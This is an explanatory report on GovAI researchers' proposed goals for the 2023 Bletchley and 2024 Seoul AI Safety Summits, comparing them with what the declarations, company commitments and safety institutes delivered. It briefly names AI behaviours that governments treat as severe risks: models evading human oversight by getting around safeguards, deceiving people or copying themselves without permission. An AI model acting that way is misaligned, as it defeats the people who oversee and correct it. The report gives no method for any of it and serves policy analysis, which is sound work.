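# GovAI's proposed goals for the international AI Safety Summits, and what the summits delivered

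## What GovAI researchers proposed before the first summit

The AI Safety Summits began as international meetings on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Meetings followed in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026), and Geneva is due to host the next in 2027. Governments, AI companies and researchers attend. The summits have produced joint statements, company pledges and a scientific assessment of AI risk, but they do not make laws. Before the first two summits, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit that began at the University of Oxford, published proposals for what the meetings should achieve.

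### Background

Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded GovAI in 2018 inside the university's Future of Humanity Institute. It became independent in 2021, and Ben Garfinkel now leads it. GovAI says it focuses on the threats that general-purpose AI systems may pose to security. Its largest funder has been Open Philanthropy. In 2023 it also had close ties to the UK government, which hosted the first summit. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024*, it wrote memos for UK policymakers, seconded staff to the science and technology department, and gave remarks at the summit. So where an official text resembles a GovAI post, officials may have got the idea through private contact or reached it on their own.

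The UK government announced the summit on 7 June 2023, a week after dozens of experts had compared the danger from AI to that of pandemics and nuclear weapons. The press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, gave few details. Countries, companies and researchers would meet in the autumn to discuss the risks of AI and how international action could reduce them. The government linked the summit to earlier work in the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, and in the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries. It also stressed the role of "likeminded allies". The release mentioned China only in a ranking of AI powers, so it was unclear whether the UK meant to invite China.

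The summit's subject was "frontier AI". The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined this as highly capable general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the time. In 2023 that mainly meant the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, according to the government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper with several GovAI authors, instead defined frontier models by their potential danger. Under its definition, a frontier model is one that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, such as enabling a non-expert to make a new biological weapon. In practice the two definitions cover much the same models, because Anderljung and colleagues advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading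 models could be that dangerous.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which Garfinkel co-wrote, described two kinds of model evaluation, or test of a model's properties, that matter for severe harm. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could, for instance, break into computer systems or help someone build a weapon. An alignment evaluation measures whether the model is inclined to use such abilities harmfully. Developers would use the results to make decisions about training as well as release. A developer would test weaker models before a large training run, test the new model at intervals during the run, and delay or pause if the results were worrying enough. It could then study the cause, change the training method or train a smaller model instead.

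A declaration that governments issue at a summit is normally a political commitment, not a treaty. Australia's foreign ministry explains in its guidance note, *Australia’s practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, that such a text does not by itself create legal rights or obligations. Governments signal the difference through their wording. Under Australian practice, "shall" and "agree" belong in treaties, while "will" and "decide" belong in weaker instruments. The US government told the UN's International Law Commission, in *Information Provided by the United States of America on its Practice*, that non-binding texts let states record shared understandings with minimal procedure, and that a US president can conclude one without approval from Congress. With less than five months between the summit's announcement and its opening at Bletchley, a non-binding text was the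 realistic choice, although a government could ignore it without breaking any law.

### The workshop and its six outcomes

Soon after the announcement, GovAI held a small expert workshop on what the summit might be for. The government did not help organise it. Participants met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Garfinkel and Lennart Heim, then a GovAI researcher working on the governance of computing hardware, wrote up the ideas. *On the UK Summit*, a later review of the event, dates their post to 10 July 2023.

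In *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, Garfinkel and Heim sorted the suggestions into six groups without ranking them. They presented the post as drawing on the workshop, but not as a consensus statement. Like all GovAI blog posts, it represents its authors' views, not the organisation's. Because of the rule of anonymity, readers cannot tell how many attendees backed any given idea.

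Joint statements and commitments by governments come first on it. Garfinkel and Heim expected such texts to establish a shared understanding of risk, to influence the norms and priorities of later AI governance, and to give private labs some guidance. Their baseline was modest: a statement acknowledging that extreme safety risks are a global priority. That would oblige nobody to do anything in particular, though it would give officials an agreed sentence to point to in later negotiations. (The text that governments eventually issued was the Bletchley Declaration.)

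States could also plant "the seeds" of new international institutions, either by committing to create them or just by agreeing to discuss them further. The post lists possible functions:

- housing research
- developing expert consensus and shared standards
- providing evaluation and auditing
- helping states to reach international agreements

The post gives no design, budget or membership. It also doesn't mention a scientific report, which later became one of the summit series' main products. The closest item is the institution that would develop expert consensus. By the eve of the summit, the London think tank Chatham House had raised the more specific possibility that a new British AI safety institute might be the precursor of a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments (Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating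 momentum for effective governance* (2023)).

The third outcome more openly served the UK's national interest. The UK could use the summit to establish itself as the leader in AI policy, show its initiatives to the other delegations and help those initiatives spread. Garfinkel and Heim had in mind a regime for sharing information and evaluating models, plans for a linked licensing regime, and guidance to labs on releasing and scaling up models. This depended on the UK having such policies ready. The June press release had described an expert taskforce with £100 million and a further £900 million for computing capacity, but no licensing plan.

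On company commitments, Garfinkel and Heim argued in the post that labs will not make some shared commitments by default, because of their commercial incentives and because legal constraints limit how far they can coordinate. A company that alone diverts money to safety or stops a training run puts itself at a disadvantage, because its rivals can catch up. An agreement among all the companies would remove that disadvantage, but legal constraints may stand in the way. Garfinkel and Heim do not say which laws they mean. The most likely is competition law, which restricts deals between rivals to hold back products. Public pressure or government encouragement offers a way around both obstacles, since a summit host can ask every company for the same pledge at the same time, and no company has to go first or bargain with its competitors. Garfinkel and Heim do not discuss whether a pledge made this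 way would satisfy competition authorities.

They gave four examples of what companies might promise:

- to share further information with governments
- to invest a minimum portion of their resources in safety
- to pause development temporarily if certain evaluation results occur
- to adopt responsible policies on scaling, meaning the training of ever larger and more capable models

The pause is the most demanding of these. It is conditional, so a company whose models passed the tests would never have to stop. But it works only if someone decides in advance which test results would trigger it, and the post doesn't suggest a threshold. Policies of the fourth kind are now usually called safety frameworks.

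Writing in the same month, GovAI's Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation, such as pledges, an important first step but thought it unlikely to give sufficient protection. They wanted governments to have safety standards drawn up, to require frontier developers to register and report, and to enforce compliance, perhaps by licensing. A summit could produce pledges within a single autumn, but the other measures needed legislation.

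The fifth group of suggestions was about awareness. Demonstrations of risk, discussions, statements and press coverage could all teach people about the problem and the options for governing it. Garfinkel and Heim singled out the safety of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can do. They thought it useful for government, industry, civil society, the media and the public to share this awareness. This is the hardest of the six outcomes to check afterwards, because the post includes no measure of it.

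Finally, participants could commit to annual summits and to further discussions between them. The aim was to keep up momentum and make progress on issues, such as new institutions, that a two-day meeting could only raise. Expert-led working groups, which the UK or the OECD might host, would continue the work. Several of the other outcomes depend on this one, because the beginnings of an institution or a promise from a company would achieve little without follow-up.

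### Whether to invite China

Garfinkel and Heim gave more space to China than to any of the six outcomes. They wrote that global AI governance will probably fail if it does not ultimately include China, because a major AI power without responsible safety policies could threaten the security of every other state. They also argued that other countries could not rely on export controls to hold China back, since controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment would probably only delay its ability to build high-risk models.

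The OECD, the G7 and meetings that the United States initiates would exclude China by default. The United Nations includes China, but some attendees thought it might struggle to make progress for structural reasons. If China had to be included somewhere, that left the summit, which had no fixed membership and whose host could invite whom it liked. In the memo *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), including Garfinkel, later made a similar point about the whole series, crediting it with filling gaps that the OECD, the G7 and the UN had left.

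Garfinkel and Heim thought that starting with a small group of allies and bringing China in at the second or third summit might work much less well than inviting it to the first. China would be more likely to adopt a global framework if it could legitimately see itself as a co-creator, which it could not do if others had drafted the text before it arrived. Chinese AI policy also had a "plasticity" in 2023 that it might soon lose, as the government wrote its own rules and took public positions that it would later have to defend.

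The point about venues is hard to dispute because it rests on membership. Events gave some support to the worry about plasticity, since by September the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, was referring to China's newly enacted measures on generative AI services. It is less certain that China could be influenced. Fynn Heide, a GovAI research scholar who followed Chinese AI policy and the only attendee the post names, argued that the summit could have a positive effect. The post adds that prominent Chinese academics had signed a public statement on AI risk and that Chinese actors were signalling an interest in global governance. Signatures from academics are fairly weak evidence about a government, and the post gives no earlier case in which an early invitation had the predicted effect.

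One attendee disagreed with inviting China at all, stressing that Chinese participation could make the summit less productive by causing more disagreement, and perhaps open discord, among the participants. The post also mentions that other states and organisations might be less keen to take part, and that some topics might be avoided or discussed only guardedly in front of Chinese representatives.

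Garfinkel and Heim replied that smaller groups could hold side meetings or talk in other venues, which would partly meet the concerns. This seems to address the last concern best, since allies could speak freely in those smaller groups. It does less about open discord in the main session, and almost nothing for a government that is reluctant to attend alongside China. They conceded that a trade-off remained and suggested that the UK ask other likely participants for their views. The UK did invite China, which attended.

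### The official objectives and a more ambitious list

Eight weeks after the post, on 4 September 2023, the UK government published five objectives for the summit:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need for action
- a forward process for international collaboration on safety
- appropriate measures for individual organisations to take
- areas for joint safety research, including the evaluation of models and new standards
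- a showcase of how safe development lets AI do good around the world

The government's objectives on risk, follow-up and company conduct overlap considerably with those in Garfinkel and Heim's post. However, they do not include new institutions, and the objective on companies lists measures they should take without asking them to promise anything. The government also wanted to showcase AI's benefits, which the post does not propose. Chatham House called the government's objectives relatively modest and expected the summit to start a process, not to deliver a regulatory framework.

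The Future of Life Institute's *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) went much further. In March, the institute had organised an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months on the largest AI experiments, regardless of evaluation results. Its recommendations, published on 10 September, included a draft declaration. Under this draft, governments would meet every six months instead of every year, and their national strategies would include mandatory independent audits before the release of potentially dangerous systems. A working group would draw up the blueprint for a global agency in time for the next summit. The institute also wanted all the major AI powers, including China, to attend, and asked that companies submit their safety plans beforehand so that other governments could examine them.

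The two lists contain similar recommendations on China and follow-up meetings, but they are not fully independent. The institute's document links to the papers by Anderljung and colleagues and by Shevlane and colleagues, and it recommends Heim as an expert for the summit's preparatory meetings. The lists differ mainly in how much they would require of governments. Garfinkel and Heim collected outcomes that a summit could produce by itself, while the institute used the summit to call for binding national law.

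The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, took a position between them in *Our work related to the UK AI Safety Summit*. It wanted company commitments detailed enough for outsiders to check whether companies kept them, and a promise from governments to introduce reporting requirements. Garfinkel and Heim's list includes new institutions that might evaluate and audit, and the UK's own regime for sharing information and evaluating models, but it does not include making the company pledges themselves easy to verify.

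## What the Bletchley summit delivered

About 150 people attended the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, including ministers, company executives, academics and members of civil society groups. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) collects the results. Soon afterwards, Heim wrote on social media that the summit had met the six outcomes listed in the July post, although he thought it remained to be seen whether British policies would spread. His assessment was not independent, since he had helped write the list, and the comparison below is somewhat stricter.

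| Outcome in the July 2023 post | What happened at Bletchley | How close it came |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statements and commitments by governments | 28 countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration | Close on risk, but with few firm commitments |
| Seeds of new international institutions | An international scientific report; national safety institutes in the UK and the US | Partial: no new international body |
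| A showcase for UK policy | A safety institute and a guide to good practice for companies | Partial: no licensing plan |
| Commitments from AI companies | Seven companies published safety policies; ten joined a loosely worded statement on testing | Partial: no shared promise to pause or to spend a minimum on safety |
| Awareness of risks | The Declaration, a government paper on frontier AI and wide press coverage | Probably met, but hard to measure |
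| Annual summits and further talks | South Korea and France agreed to host the next two | Met |

### The Declaration

Governments agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) on the first day. They warned of the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. This harm could be deliberate, through misuse, or unintentional, if people lose control of a model that does not do what they intended. The signatories were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier AI might amplify disinformation.

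This comes close to Garfinkel and Heim's baseline of calling extreme safety risks a global priority. But the governments did not mention human extinction, and they used "especially urgent" to describe the need to better understand the risks and possible responses.

The signatories' agenda had two parts. The first was to identify risks of shared concern and build a scientific understanding of them. The second was for each country to build its own "risk-based policies", including tools for safety testing, more transparency from developers and more expertise inside government. The signatories recognised that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws, and they used "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. They said frontier developers had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans for managing dangerous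 capabilities. The declaration did not require any government to pass an AI law.

These hedges probably made it easier for China, the EU and the United States to accept the same document, but they also made it vague. In *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues judged the first summit "largely a success" but found that the Declaration only briefly elaborated its goals and said little about how later summits would work towards them.

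### The scientific report and the safety institutes

On the second day, countries agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the writing group, with support from leading academics. According to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), an advisory panel of nominees from the 30 nations invited to Bletchley, the UN and the EU would advise Bengio on the content and promote the findings at home. This gave governments some stake in the report while leaving a scientist in charge of it. The July post had listed expert consensus as a job for a new institution, and the summit started that work without creating the institution.

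The UK also turned its expert taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. In London on 1 November, US Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American one. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the British institute would test new models and do frontier research, while the American one, inside the federal standards agency, would turn an existing AI risk management framework into technical guidance that other agencies could use in making rules.

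Heim counted the two institutes as the beginnings of new international institutions. That is generous, since each belongs to one government, though they planned to work together. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, called on the first day for an international AI organisation under the UN. The Declaration contains no such plan and refers instead to "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives".

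The institute gave Britain something to show the other delegations, as hoped in the July post, but the United States drew some attention away. Two days before the summit, President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to notify the US government when training potentially dangerous models and to share their safety test results, according to Perrigo's (2023) TIME article, *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*. Garfinkel and Heim had imagined the UK presenting an information-sharing regime of this kind.

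The agreement on further meetings was more straightforward. South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France would host the next in-person summit a year after Bletchley. The first follow-up would therefore come sooner than under the annual schedule proposed in the July post.

### The companies' safety policies

On 27 October, days before the summit, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their safety policies, and the UK government released a 42-point guide to good practice. Writing for the University of Cambridge, a researcher who had helped check six large companies against the guide called it ambitious. The researcher warned that some companies were putting in less work than others, and that even the most careful might not be doing enough.

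The published policies helped outsiders compare the companies, but they fell some way short of the shared commitments that Garfinkel and Heim had described. Each company wrote about its own practices. Garfinkel and colleagues later suggested that companies "explicitly commit to adhering" to these policies, which they had not done at Bletchley.

The idea of a conditional pause made little progress. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection, told reporters at the summit that he saw no evidence of significant catastrophic harm from models of GPT-4's size and that he opposed a pause on the next generation. But he said the industry would have to consider a pause seriously within about five years.

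### The testing agreement

The summit's most concrete promise was about pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders such as a government institute examine a model before its release. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced it on 2 November. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the chair of that day's session, sets out the promise in writing. It lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU. It also lists the companies Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

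The statement's wording is loose. Participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in testing, and "will plan to collaborate" and share results where they can do so securely. They also recognise that they have a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models developed in their countries. No company commits in the statement to hand over a particular model by a particular date, and the statement has no provision for models that do badly in testing.

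The UK government used firmer language in its summary of the summit. It wrote that companies had agreed to support independent testing of the next iteration of their models, and it welcomed their commitments to let the new institute test models before deployment. Both documents appeared on 2 November. People could later disagree about whether a company had broken its word, depending on which document they read.

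Perrigo found that the announcement lacked detail. Sunak had already said in June that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give the UK "early or priority access" to their models, and he did not explain what the new agreement added. He also did not say whether governments would receive a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) or only be able to send it queries.

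In February 2024 the Financial Times reported, in a story relayed by China Daily, that people close to the companies wanted the institute to work faster and stressed that its tests did not legally oblige the companies to change or delay a product. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied that companies had agreed to testing before release and that the institute was putting this into practice.

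In April, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had yet to give the institute access to their models before release. Google DeepMind was the only one of the four developers in the report that had done so, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg of Meta said his company's main relationship was with the American institute. Meta's position is more consistent with the chair's statement than with the summary, because the statement gives governments a role in testing models developed in their own countries.

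The institute (AISI) gave a more positive account in a spring 2024 update. It had tested one frontier model before deployment and reported "real engagement" from leading companies. But Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that a committee of British MPs found the institute had been unable to examine some developers' models, and asked the next government to name any company that had refused access.

Access then improved, at least formally. Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* reports that later in 2024 the two companies signed memorandums giving the American institute access to new models before and after release. Hersey (2024) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that by November the British institute had tested 16 models in its first year, including one from OpenAI. Some of these may already have been on the market.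 The British institute still had no statutory powers, so companies took part voluntarily.

### China on the second day

China signed the Declaration. Its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, shared a stage with the US commerce secretary and called for collaboration on the unintended harms of frontier models (Hall and Ray, 2023, *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*).

The UK government's official programme planned the second day as a meeting of "a small group of governments, companies and experts" under Sunak. The National (2023) listed the US, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN at the leaders' session, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining remotely. The testing statement lists all of these except the UN, plus Canada, but not China.

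Wu was missing from that day's handshakes and group photograph, and early reports assumed that China had stayed away. The next day his ministry said that he had attended a ministerial meeting, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. Hall and Ray also place him in the closed meetings of government leaders. These accounts do not make clear whether he sat in Sunak's session or in one of the roundtables that other British ministers chaired that day. China did not back the testing agreement, and the ministry declined to say why. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had told Bloomberg beforehand that like-minded countries would hold some sessions that "it might not be appropriate for China to join".

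Garfinkel and Heim had largely foreseen this arrangement when they wrote of side meetings among "smaller subsets of participants", but Sunak's meeting was the summit's main session for leaders. Their argument about co-creation implies that China gained a stake in the Declaration but not in the testing agreement. The fear that China's presence would prevent any useful result did not come true, although some British MPs had criticised the invitation.

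### Ideas left for later summits

National officials at Bletchley did not try to agree enforceable rules. The UK government did record a set of "more ambitious policies" that participants discussed and agreed to take up again:

- putting the existing voluntary commitments on a legal or regulatory footing in due course
- requiring proof that a model is safe before deployment, perhaps only above a set level of capability
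- government testing early in training runs
- limits on how often a model may fail or surprise its users
- safety testing in the places where people use AI, with an infallible off-switch in critical infrastructure

Participants also debated openly released models, interference in elections and fair access to AI's benefits. The summary does not say who proposed what.

Requiring proof of safety would have been the biggest change. Unlike the conditional pause in the July post, it would have had governments presume a model dangerous until someone showed otherwise, a much harder standard to meet when the science of testing is immature. Binding rules of any kind seemed distant, and one policymaker familiar with the international talks told CSIS not to expect them soon.

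### The dispute over the summit's focus

Some critics thought the summit was about the wrong risks, or too few. Two months beforehand, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) made this objection in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They argued that defining "safety" mainly by extreme risks would leave every existing AI system outside international governance, even though such systems already discriminate against job applicants and help people spread misinformation. They wanted the definition to cover accidents, misuse, harms from how companies build AI, such as poor labour practices, and wider effects such as concentrated economic power. They also pointed out that capability is an incomplete guide to danger, because a system far behind the frontier can cause unexpected harm in a new setting.

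The usual reply is that governments can work on both. The chair's summary records that addressing frontier risks is "not mutually exclusive" with addressing existing harms. Davies and Birtwistle partly agreed, writing that this "need not be a zero-sum game" because testing before release and greater accountability for developers would help with many kinds of risk. The reply is convincing for those measures, but less so for problems such as labour practices or market power, which testing a model would not reveal. Governments would also still have to choose which problems get officials' limited time.

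The Declaration partly met the critics' concerns, as governments affirmed that bias, privacy and deceptive content needed urgent attention. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told TIME that the scope seemed to have widened late in the process. She welcomed this but still thought that industry had captured the conversation. However, the Declaration's two-part agenda is explicitly for frontier risk, and there is no comparable programme for present harms. Hall and Ray suspected that so many countries could unite more easily around vague long-term risks than around disputes over copyright or election disinformation. They asked the Korean and French hosts to make room for those disputes.

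## The proposals for the second summit and the results in Seoul

Garfinkel, Anderljung and Heim wrote *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit* with Robert Trager, Ben Clifford and Elizabeth Seger. GovAI dates the post to 4 March 2024, eleven weeks before the Seoul summit opened. The post gives the six authors' own advice to the organisers, whereas the 2023 post mostly passed on ideas from a workshop. It mentions China only as a signatory of the Bletchley Declaration, although the 2023 post discussed whether to invite China at greater length than any other question.

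### Why forums lose momentum

Garfinkel and colleagues started from the observation that international forums often become less productive over time. If participants lose sight of a forum's purpose, or stop believing the forum can achieve it, they still turn up but their participation becomes "pro forma". For every summit, governments would have to decide how senior a person to send, how much work to put into negotiations beforehand and whether to sign bold commitments.

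These decisions affect one another because participants notice how much effort the others make. If a large government sends a junior minister, other governments may expect less from the meeting and keep their own leaders at home, and the poor results would give everyone a reason to do even less next time. Garfinkel and colleagues argued that rising ambition would reinforce itself in the same way. On this view, the second summit also mattered because it would set expectations for the rest of the series.

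The theory is plausible, but the post gives no example of a forum that declined or recovered like this. The lower turnout in Seoul is weak evidence that passivity was leading to more passivity. Before the summit, Digital Watch's *Emerging challenges and diminished attendance at the second global AI safety summit* reported that the EU's top technology regulators and the governments of Canada, the Netherlands and Brazil had either declined their invitations or not yet decided. Canada, the Netherlands and the EU each went on to endorse at least one of the summit's texts, but Brazil did not. The organisers had also planned a small, largely virtual meeting from the start. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* confirms that attendance fell, but treats this as normal for a "mini summit".

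### Three goals for the organisers

Garfinkel and colleagues proposed that the summit maintain ambition by building a shared understanding of the need for progress, showcasing what participants had achieved since Bletchley, and starting a long-term roadmap.

Clarity meant understanding both the risks and how ready the world was for them. For the risks, the organisers could present early findings from the scientific report that Bengio was leading. For readiness, they could hold discussions on "preparedness gaps", such as weak techniques for preventing misuse, poor procedures for assessing risk, and missing auditing services, safety standards and regulation. They could also commission a report on global preparedness to accompany the scientific one. The model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which covers both the likely effects of climate change and the options for limiting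 it and adapting to it.

The showcase would consist of progress reports. Government institutes would present new research, such as work on testing models, and governments would describe their domestic initiatives. Companies would update the safety policies they had published before Bletchley, and more companies from outside the US and UK would join them. Only six months separated the two summits, so the reports might have been short. But Garfinkel and colleagues thought visible progress would persuade participants that the problems were tractable.

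The third goal was the most demanding. Garfinkel and colleagues wanted the next communiqué to state the aims of the series in more detail, and gave the example of supporting international standards for developing and releasing frontier AI. Since such aims take years, they proposed "forward processes" that would continue from one summit to the next:

- companies would publish revised safety policies at each summit and commit to adhering to them, preferably with thresholds based on what a model can do
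- independent experts might write an annual commentary on the companies' reports
- the scientific report would have recurring updates, perhaps once a year
- a working group would investigate whether frontier AI requires new international institutions, such as an "IPCC for AI"

The commentary is a small part of the post, but it is useful because a company can describe its own practices favourably every year, and readers without technical knowledge would struggle to tell whether anything had improved. As for the working group, Garfinkel and colleagues left open whether new institutions were necessary. They argued that nobody had yet investigated the question authoritatively, although academics had begun to study it and a UN advisory body had listed the functions that institutions would have to fulfil.

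### How the Seoul texts compare

The summit took place on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the EU met by video and agreed the Seoul Declaration and an attached Statement of Intent on the science of AI safety. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. All three texts appear in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). The company pledges, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, are a separate document.

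| Proposal in the March 2024 post | Result in Seoul | How close it came |
|---|---|---|
| Present early findings of the scientific report | Interim report came out on 17 May and ministers took note of it | Met |
| Discuss or report on preparedness gaps | Related points in the Ministerial Statement, but no dedicated report | Weak |
| Progress reports from institutes, companies and governments | Test results from the UK institute, company presentations, plans for new institutes | Largely met |
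| A more detailed statement of the aims of the series | Three broad aims: safety, innovation and inclusivity | Missed |
| Company commitments to thresholds and adherence | 16 companies agreed to both | Met |
| Revised company policies at every summit, with independent commentary | One deadline, the summit in France; no commentary | Partial |
| Recurring updates of the scientific report | Support for "future evidence-based reports", without a schedule | Partial |
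| A working group on new institutions | None | Missed |

Both governments and companies reported on their progress. Just before the summit, the UK's institute published results from tests it had run in April on publicly available models, covering cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomy and the strength of safeguards (AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report*). On the first day, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, released a strategy for the American institute, and South Korea pledged to set up its own, according to the Korea Economic Institute of America's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*. CSIS reports that some companies told the leaders' session what safety measures they had taken. These statements fell short of the updated written reports that Garfinkel and colleagues had wanted, which outsiders could have compared with the 2023 versions.

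### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The company pledges were the summit's clearest match with the post. Nine of the 16 signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, has eight numbered paragraphs. A signatory's main duties are to:

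- assess a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately mitigates them, and check whether a model has breached them or is getting close
- explain how safeguards will keep risk within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights
- set out in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold
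- assign the people and resources needed to keep these promises
- tell the public how it is carrying them out, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society

The fourth duty contains the strongest promise. Companies will continue to develop and deploy a model only if they judge that safeguards would keep its remaining risk below the threshold. If no safeguards can do that, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is close to the conditional pause that Garfinkel and Heim listed in July 2023, which made little progress at Bletchley.

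To see how the duties fit together, suppose a Canadian company is training a model and worries that it could help amateurs make a biological weapon. The company designs a harmless planning task that resembles the dangerous one. In its framework, it calls the risk intolerable if amateurs with the model succeed at the task at least 20 percentage points more often than amateurs with only a search engine. It consults the Canadian government on this threshold, publishes its reasons and describes a situation that would count as intolerable.

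Halfway through training the gap is 6 points, so the company continues training. By the end the gap is 31 points. The company can't release the model yet, but it doesn't have to abandon it. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters its answers and tightens the security of the weights, because a thief could remove the refusals. Expert testers then try to get around the safeguards, and amateurs using the testers' best tricks show a gap of only 7 points. The company may now release the model. It publishes the result and shares the more sensitive details with the government.

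If the gap had stayed at 25 points, the company would have had to hold the model back and stop developing it until it found better safeguards. The answer would also change if the company wanted to let anyone download the weights, because users could then remove the filter and probably undo the refusal training. The original 31 points would then be a better guide to the risk than the 7.

The example also shows how much the commitments let the company decide. It chose the threshold of 20, designed the task and judged the result, while a rival could choose 40. The company could even raise its threshold after seeing the score, since signatories may change their approach if they publicly explain why. Companies should take account of outside evaluations "as appropriate", but they need only say how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing the risks. No one is responsible for checking compliance,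 and there is no penalty for breaking a commitment.

The main value of the commitments seems to be that outsiders can hold a company to what it has published. In the UK government's press release announcing them, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Garfinkel called them "a crucial and historic step forward" and expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would have to accompany it. These views are compatible, since a public threshold makes a broken promise easier to see, but a government needs a law to force a company to keep its promise.

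### The interim scientific report and the network of institutes

Bengio's group published the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI four days before the summit. According to the UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, the report describes benefits in areas such as healthcare and drug discovery, and harms such as fraud and large-scale disinformation. It also records substantial disagreement among experts over what current systems could do, how long rapid progress would last, and the likelihood of extreme outcomes such as AI-enabled terrorism and a loss of human control.

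Participants therefore had the preliminary findings in time for the summit, as Garfinkel and colleagues had hoped. The findings gave them a common account of the evidence but did not bring them to agree on how worried to be. Ministers looked forward to a final version before the French summit and resolved to work together on future reports. They did not promise to publish a report every year or say who would pay for future reports.

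Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU signed the Statement of Intent, which dealt with the government institutes. They expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network" for the science of AI safety. Possible activities included sharing information about models, monitoring harmful incidents, building tests together and making their technical methods compatible. The UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* made the network sound more settled than the statement did, much as the government's summary of Bletchley had done with the testing agreement. In this case the governments followed through and launched the network that November, as Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) records.

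The network was the closest Seoul came to creating a new international institution, but the Statement of Intent gives it no secretariat, budget or powers. Garfinkel and colleagues had not proposed a network, and it does not do the job of the proposed working group. Such a group would have asked which tasks national institutes cannot perform even when they cooperate, such as certifying that a country's AI rules meet an international standard.

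### The ministers' plan for severe-risk thresholds

Governments went further on thresholds than the post had asked. Garfinkel and colleagues wanted companies to adopt them. In the Ministerial Statement, governments also planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe without appropriate safeguards. Their "ambition" was to develop proposals before the French summit.

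The ministers named two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. A model might meaningfully help non-state groups to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by getting around its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers were much more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, which named broad fields such as biotechnology and cybersecurity.

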